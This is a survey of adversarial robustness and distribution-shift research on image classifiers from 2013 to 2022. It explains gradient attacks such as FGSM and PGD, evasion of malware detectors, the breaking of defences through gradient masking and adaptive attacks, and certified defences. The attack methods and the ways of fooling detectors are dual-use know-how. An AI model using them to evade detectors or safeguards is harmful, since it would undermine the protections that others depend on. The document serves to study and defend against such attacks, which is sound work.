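# Adversarial robustness and distribution-shift research on image classifiers after attention moved to language models

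## How image classifiers fail, and why safety researchers studied it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to cause an error. Research on distribution shift studies a related problem, which is that models often do worse when the data they encounter in use differ from their training data. Both subjects developed around image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. They accounted for much of the academic work on AI safety between about 2014 and 2022. Four lines of research came out of this period. Adversarial training teaches a model on images altered to cause errors, and certified robustness provides proofs that no small change to an image can alter the model's answer. Out-of-distribution detection flags images unlike the training data, and distribution-shift benchmarks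 measure accuracy on pictures from new sources. After late 2022, safety researchers turned most of their attention to large language models.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A digital colour photograph is a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, usually converts the scores into probabilities, and outputs the class with the highest score. A neural network computes the scores through many layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable constants called weights.

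Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a number that is small when the output is good and large when it is bad. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. For a picture of a cat, it is about 0.1 if the model gives "cat" 90%, and about 4.6 if it gives "cat" 1%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats this over many labelled pictures.

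Gradients can be used to attack a classifier as well as to train it. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, compares the two problems. Training searches for the weights θ that minimise loss(θ, x, y) for an image x with label y. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and searches for a change δ to the pixels, from some permitted set, that maximises loss(θ, x + δ, y). The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which to change them. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of taking a picture of an airplane, finding the direction in which the probability of "cat" increases, and changing the picture slightly in that direction.

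### The first attacks, 2013 and 2014

Spammers and malware writers had long altered their material to get past filters and detectors. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published at a conference in 2013) described a way to find such alterations using gradients, which worked on most common classifiers, including neural networks. In one example, a handwritten "3" was altered until a simple classifier labelled it "7", although the result looked only faintly like a 7. The main test used PDF files carrying malware. The detectors counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. An attacker without access to the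 detector, who trained a substitute on 100 files, did only slightly worse.

The neural networks in this experiment seemed much harder to evade, but only because the attack stalled. Their output was almost flat over wide regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped making progress after a few steps. It started working again when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards typical harmless ones. Many later defences got good results because researchers similarly mistook a stalled attack for a robust model.

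Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network give it a label of their choosing, while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered version that a person could hardly tell from the original. AlexNet, whose 2012 competition win set off the boom in deep learning, labelled a series of these altered photographs "ostrich".

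Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, so general sensitivity to noise could not explain the failures. They also trained two networks on separate halves of the data and altered digits to fool one of them. The other network misclassified only 5.9% of these digits. With the changes enlarged to a size of 0.1, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The weakness was therefore not specific to one network or training set, and an attacker could exploit it without having the target model.

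A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it takes about as much computation as one step of training. With ε at 0.007, it made GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, label a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with high confidence. On CIFAR-10, with a larger ε of 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, a network mislabelled 87% of the attacked test images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. The method's speed also made it practical to generate attacked images during training, which is the idea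 behind adversarial training.

### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples are rare but spread densely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the cause was much simpler and could be seen in even the most basic classifier.

Take a linear classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight, adds up the products and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may move each by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. To push the score down, the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Each move shifts the score by only 0.0003, but all the shifts have the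 same sign:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The sum ignores the few values so close to black or white that they cannot move the full distance. If the score is the logarithm of the odds for "cat", the attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 60% to 36% without visibly changing any pixel. Random changes of the same size have almost no effect because they mostly cancel, so a classifier can cope with heavy noise and still fail under a faint attack. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the typical shift in the score is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the attack's.

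In general, the score moves by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so with a fixed budget per pixel, the effect grows with the size of the image. With weights of the same average size, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would allow a shift of about 47. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack with an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

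The arithmetic above is exact for linear models, but deep networks are not linear, so for them it is a good intuition but an incomplete account. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easy, and they took the success of their one-step attack as evidence. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave as one linear function within each small region of image space and as another in the next. If the linear explanation held exactly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found them in different regions, with more region boundaries along the attack direction than along a random one.

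One of the rival explanations, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that tiny changes can erase. The statistician Cosma Shalizi keeps an annotated reading list, *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018), and accepts there that such fragile patterns exist and carry over to ordinary test images. Shalizi is less convinced that a network restricted to sturdier patterns would withstand new attacks.

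### Threat models, budgets and robust accuracy

A claim that a model is robust means nothing without a threat model, which states what the model is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or a particular one. Most work on images limits the attacker's capabilities with a perturbation budget, ε. An image x′ then counts as an adversarial example for x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε.

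The distance is usually measured with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the worked example, the attack has an L-infinity size of 8/255 and an L2 size of about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could also switch three values from fully dark to fully bright and leave the other 3,069 alone, which would exceed the L-infinity budget of 8/255. A robustness figure measured under one norm therefore does not apply under the other.

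A white-box attacker has the complete model and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" for the cases between, such as an attacker who knows a network's design but not its weights. Black-box attacks are more realistic, but researchers mostly test under white-box conditions, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret. White-box access also permits the strongest attacks, so it gives the most accurate measure of a defence, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes. Withholding the gradients offers little protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model on the target's outputs, develop an attack on the substitute and rely on it transferring to the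 target.

The standard score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Finding the worst possible change to an image is usually intractable, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure.

It is unclear how well these results apply to real attackers, who have no reason to stay within 8/255 of an existing picture. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-norm threat model is "highly limited", but argue that a model that fails even under these narrow rules will almost certainly fail under looser ones. They also argue that searching for worst cases is useful even when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while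 a determined search for the worst case has a much better chance.

### Three failures that are easy to confuse

Most of machine learning relies on the assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same source, as Goodfellow (2018) noted in a keynote lecture on adversarial defences. A high test score reliably predicts performance in use only if that assumption holds. In practice the assumption fails in several ways, and people often call all of them failures of robustness.

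The case described so far is a small, deliberate change to an image. Someone picks the worst change available, but the correct label stays the same, and the model should still give it.

When an image belongs to a class the classifier wasn't trained on, none of its labels is correct. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a fish. The model should signal that it can't classify the picture, but an ordinary classifier has no label for that and may answer with great confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 1,000 images of random noise to a CIFAR-10 network. For 93.4% of them, the network gave some class a probability above one half, and about half of these false detections were frogs. They managed to train a network on handwritten digits that no longer made this mistake on random noise, but a single gradient-sign step applied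 to the noise fooled it again.

In a changed setting, the pictures come from a new camera, another hospital's scanner or a different country, but the classes stay the same and there is no attacker. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) call the training distribution p₀ and the one in use p*. They want a model to perform well on p*, and they want some way to tell when it performs badly. One classical remedy assumes that only the mix of images has changed, and that the relation between image and label has not. It weights each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x). The estimates become very unstable when the two distributions are far apart, and checking the assumption requires labels from the new setting.

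An unfamiliar class can be hard to distinguish from a changed setting. In an example from the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a cat detector trained only on house cats and dogs is shown a wild cat. Whether the wild cat is a new class or a new kind of cat depends on what the designers meant by "cat", which may not be clear from the training pictures.

### Why this counted as AI safety

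In 2016 much public discussion of AI risk concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could experiment on at once. They defined accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and listed robustness to distributional shift among five research problems. They worried most about silent failure, such as a wrong diagnosis made so confidently that nobody sends the scan to a doctor. Image classifiers made this kind of behaviour easy to measure. A trained system did well on its test but badly outside the test's conditions, and researchers could count the errors and compare remedies. OpenAI gave the same reason in 2017, calling adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that was open to short-term work and hard enough to need serious research. In 2018 DeepMind's safety team also made robustness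 one of three parts of the field, alongside specification and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*), and CSET later used the same three headings. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021), a new research agenda drawn up a year before the turn to language models, listed robustness first, ahead of monitoring and alignment.

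## Adversarial training and public leaderboards, 2017 to 2022

Networks trained on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method learned to resist little beyond that attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that such networks had no resistance on CIFAR-10 to an attacker who took several smaller steps, even when each pixel value could change by at most eight brightness levels. They trained networks on images from this stronger attack, which became the standard form of adversarial training. Most real progress up to 2022 came from improving this method. Many rival defences looked robust only because their inventors had tested them with ineffective attacks, so researchers set up shared tests and a public leaderboard to catch such mistakes.

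### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of robust training as a single formula:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the trainer picks weights that keep the loss low even after that change. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no permitted change can fool the network.

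Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Training repeats these steps for each batch of images:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Apply the fast gradient sign method with a fixed step smaller than ε.
3. Project the result back into the permitted set. Any value now more than ε from the original goes back to the limit.
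4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Update the weights with an ordinary training step, using the altered images and their original labels.

For CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of two brightness levels each, with ε set to eight levels. A value that starts at one end of its permitted range can therefore move almost to the other end.

Such a short search might not find anything close to the worst case, so Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From these results they conjectured, without proof, that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. The conjecture has held up fairly well. In 2020, a much stronger set of attacks lowered the robust accuracy of their published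 CIFAR-10 model only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

In the original tests, the defended network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes failed to learn and assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task well with ordinary training.

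Each attack step in adversarial training requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step, so seven attack steps and one weight update take roughly eight times as much computation as normal training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold.

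### Trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy

Zhang and colleagues noticed that a model can fail under attack for two reasons. It may already misclassify the unaltered image, or it may classify the image correctly but place it so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change carries it across. The robust error is the sum of these two error rates. Their method, TRADES, gives each its own term in the training loss:

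loss(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of D( f(x + δ), f(x) )

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term pushes the decision boundary away from the images by rewarding the same answer before and after the attack, whether or not that answer is correct.

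The weight β in TRADES controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In a test with a fairly small CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 added another six points of robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by another five, a much worse trade-off. With a larger network and β at 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. It also won a 2018 NeurIPS competition that had about 2,000 submissions.

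### Defences that hid the gradient

PGD uses the gradient to search for adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. Every image classified correctly before the attack is still classified correctly afterwards, so the defence seems perfect. But the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who searches for them another way will succeed. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Biggio and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2013.

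*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers proposing them all claimed robustness to white-box attacks, but none proved it. Seven of the defences relied on their gradients being unusable, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the other two, and its claimed accuracy held up.

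Some of the seven defences used operations with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran the real operation when computing the network's answer, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For example, a denoising filter returns nearly the same image it receives, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Other defences altered the image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Others ran long repeated computations that made gradients vanish or explode, so the attackers rewrote the problem in variables that avoided those computations.

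When a defense hides gradients from the attacker, the evaluation results usually show signs of it. A single-step attack may do better than a many-step one, or an attack without gradients may beat one that uses them. A larger perturbation budget may not raise the attack's success rate. With an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall to zero, since the attacker could turn every image into the same grey square, so any higher accuracy suggests a faulty attack.

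These lessons led more researchers to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that such attacks appeared in almost no defence papers in 2017, about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues also broke all 13 of the recent defences they tested from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. No single attack would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

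One of the 13 defences, k-winners-take-all, was designed to hide its gradients. It kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image made the output jump. Combined with adversarial training, its claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The defence had made adversarial training worse, because the attack used in training could not find the adversarial examples the network needed to learn to resist.

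Another defence was designed to detect attacked images by adding noise and measuring how the class scores changed. It caught 71% of attacks in its original test because ordinary attacks produce images that are either unusually close to a boundary between classes or classified with unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its class scores matched those of a normal image from another class. After they also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none of the attacks.

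Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, offered reasons why defences with weak evaluations kept getting through review. Strong evaluations are hard, and each large conference received 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them. Researchers also have little to gain from breaking their own defences, since a failed defence is difficult to publish.

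### A standard attack and a leaderboard

Robustness evaluations were often wrong even when researchers tried to follow published guidelines. In response, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

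The first two attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with large steps and halve them when progress slows, each time going back to the best point found so far. One uses the ordinary loss. With that loss, PGD stalls when a network is so confident in the correct class that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Dividing all the class scores by 1,000 would restore the gradient without changing any predictions. The other attack uses a loss from Croce and Hein that avoids this problem. It divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by another gap between scores, so the scale cancels out. This attack targets nine wrong classes in turn.

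The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% robust accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. Most models trained with a version of adversarial training lost only a few points.

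Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They addressed the objection that no automatic attack can be trusted against every defence mainly by restricting which models could enter. A model must have gradients that are generally nonzero, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude some legitimate ideas, including randomized ones, but also most of the tricks that had led earlier evaluations to overestimate robustness.

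Each entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which its owners may share privately. Croce and colleagues then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model using its owners' AutoAttack result, but they mark it "unverified" and can remove it if they never receive the model. The table ranks models by robust accuracy, with columns for clean accuracy and use of extra training data. If an outside researcher finds a stronger attack, the table also shows the resulting lower score.

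The software raises a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, which suggests gradient masking. In 2021 only one entry, a k-winners-take-all model, carried this flag. AutoAttack had already shown the defence to be weak, with 18.5% accuracy under attack, but running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered that figure to 7.4%.

### What raised the CIFAR-10 score

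The most closely watched ranking was CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The scores below are the percentages of test images that each model still classified correctly under AutoAttack, in some cases with a further attack added. The TRADES model was tested with a slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

| Work | Year | CIFAR-10 training images only | With outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 44.0 | – |
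| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 2019 | 53.1 | – |
| *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) | 2019 | – | 59.5 |
| Rice and colleagues | 2020 | 53.4 | – |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | 57.2 | 65.9 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2021 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) | 2021 | 66.1 | – |

Stopping training early was one of the easiest ways to improve robustness. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained networks become less robust on new images if they train too long, a problem called robust overfitting. Ordinary networks can usually train indefinitely without getting worse on new images. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even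 as it kept rising on the training images. Plain PGD training matched TRADES when they used the network from this peak. The published TRADES model had also come from an early point in training. Rice and colleagues concluded that stopping early could match nearly all the recent improvements to adversarial training.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) disagreed in part in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. When both methods used early stopping and networks of the same size, TRADES was still about one point ahead, a much smaller advantage than the original comparison had suggested.

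More data helped far more. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had proved that in a simple statistical model, learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), ordinary accuracy in this model takes a constant number of examples, while the same level of robust accuracy takes a number that grows with the square root of the input's dimension. That square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

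For adversarial robustness, having more images turned out to matter more than having correct labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* describes taking 500,000 unlabelled images from a large web collection, labelling them with an ordinary classifier, and then training a robust network on them all. Some of the labels are wrong, but the network still learns to give the same answer when those images are slightly altered. A network trained on the images in the ordinary way was not robust, with 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

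Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to find out what else affected the score. They increased the number of weights from 36 million in their baseline to as many as 267 million, changed the function applied inside each layer, and tested a running average of the weights instead of their final values. Together these changes raised the score from 50.8% to 57.2% without outside images, and from 58.4% to 65.9% with them.

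Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, then closed most of the gap between the two settings. Earlier researchers had tried to enlarge the training set by cutting and mixing its images, with little success. Rebuffi and colleagues found that this worked when combined with weight averaging. Averaging helps most when accuracy stays steady late in training, and mixing images keeps it from declining then. Pasting part of one image into another brought the score to 60.1%. Adding images from a diffusion model, which generates them from random noise step by step, brought it to 64.2%, and a deeper network brought it to 64.6%.

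The benefit of generated images is surprising, since the generator had learned only from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* attributes it to variety. Robust training on a million generated images alone worked better than training on the 50,000 originals alone. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also reports gains from this approach, using generated images for half of every batch. By late 2021 the top leaderboard score was 66.6%, and the best entries still used variants of PGD training. Larger sets of generated images raised scores again from 2023.

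### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarially trained networks kept losing accuracy on clean images, and researchers disagreed about whether this was unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that it can be in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. To illustrate their argument with made-up numbers, suppose each example has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time. It also has 1,000 weak features that average 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with noise ten times that size. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 reverses that average and reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack, so it gains robustness but loses almost ten points of accuracy on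 clean data.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack is unfair because it changes the input's most probable label. Once all the weak features have moved, the input looks like a member of the other class, so the classifier is right to change its answer. The same objection applies to an example from Zhang and colleagues, in which the correct label alternates along a line at intervals of ε, so the attacker can move any point into the other class.

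*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports measurements showing that images of different classes in standard test sets lie far apart relative to the attack budget. If so, a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must exist, and the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic". But this does not show how to find such a classifier from a limited number of training images, which Schmidt's result suggests may be the harder part.

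*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes part of the accuracy lost in robust training to the training objective. The standard objective trains the network to give the same output everywhere within the perturbation budget, even where the true class probabilities change, which makes the network too smooth. The paper proposes training the network to follow the true probabilities instead. This reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it, and the paper attributes the remaining loss to a shortage of data.

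The leaderboard results fit that explanation better than a fixed law. Mądry's model had 87.1% clean accuracy in Croce and Hein's tests, while the 2021 leader, trained with outside images, had 92.2% and far higher robust accuracy. However, Croce and colleagues found that every highly robust CIFAR-10 model was still noticeably less accurate than ordinary networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the gap has since narrowed but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

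## Proofs of robustness, 2018 to 2022

Even a strong attack can miss an adversarial example. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They attacked an image of an 8 with 200 steps of PGD and ten random restarts, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network still classified the image as an 8, but an exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a 2.

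A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to an image will alter the classifier's answer, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and for which the proof succeeds. Exact methods can settle every case given enough time, while conservative methods are faster but fail to certify some robust images. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which leaves out those images, and accuracy under attack. By 2022 most work used either randomized smoothing, which takes a vote of the classifier's answers on noisy copies of an image, or bound propagation, which computes limits on a network's scores.

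### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added independently to each pixel value. The classifier g outputs the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the image. A small attack shifts all the copies slightly, but their distribution still overlaps heavily with the original one, so the share of copies that f assigns to each label can change only gradually.

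Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one. Suppose f gives the top class at least a share p_A of the vote, and every other class at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

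The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which shortens the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If the noise level σ is 0.5 and the lower bound on the top class's probability, p_A, is 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. An attacker staying within that radius could change one pixel value by 163 brightness levels out of 255, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by almost three levels.

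Suppose there are only two classes, "cat" and "dog", and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of copies by δ. The proof uses no other information about f, so it must hold even for the worst f that fits the 90% figure. For that f, the region labelled "dog" contains 10% of the original cloud and as much as possible of the shifted one.

A result from statistical testing, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies this region. It consists of the points where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original cloud. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst "dog" region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Since 10% of the original cloud lies beyond it, the boundary must be 1.28σ, or 0.64, from the original image. After a shift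 of length ‖δ‖, the share of copies labelled "cat" is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A shift of 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote is tied. Any other f that fits the 90% figure does at least as well. Because a classifier with this flat boundary could exist, no proof based only on the vote shares can guarantee a larger radius.

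The guarantee holds for any f, however large or complicated, but it is useful only if f can recognise noisy images. Networks trained on clean images often cannot, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) added adversarial training. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) extended the method to existing classifiers by removing the noise before classification. Researchers later used diffusion models to remove the noise.

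### Sampling, its errors and its cost

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them for each image:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the likely winner.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
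4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

For each image, the procedure therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. In a test set of 10,000 images, this allows up to ten false certificates on average.

Sampling also caps the radius that can be proved. Even if all n copies get the same label, the true share could be slightly below 100%, and the best lower bound on it is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. The cap applies even to a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and so can't be attacked. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to 2.2. More noise raises it further but makes the images harder to classify.

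Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where no other certified defence had worked at full resolution. They reached certified accuracies of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, using the best noise level for each radius. Random guessing would score 0.1%. Clean accuracy was 67% with noise of 0.25 and 44% with noise of 1.0.

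Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card, so the evaluation used a sample of 500. At that speed, the standard set of 50,000 test photographs would take about 64 days. Predicting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by moving an image close to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

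### The limits of smoothing under L-infinity

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives L2 guarantees, but the most closely watched leaderboard used an L-infinity budget. Changing each of d pixel values by ε gives a change of L2 length ε√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so the radius of 0.64 from the worked example becomes about 3/255. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, √d is about 388, and the same radius becomes 0.4/255, which is less than half a brightness level.

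Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give equally good guarantees for other norms. Three papers in 2020 showed that this is largely impossible for L-infinity. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each of the d pixel values. A guarantee must hold for every base classifier with the same vote shares, including one that adds up the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. The noise mostly cancels in this sum, so the total typically varies by σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the total by εd. An ε of around σ/√d is therefore enough to change the vote, whatever the shape of the noise. Ordinary linear classifiers are easy to attack for the same reason.

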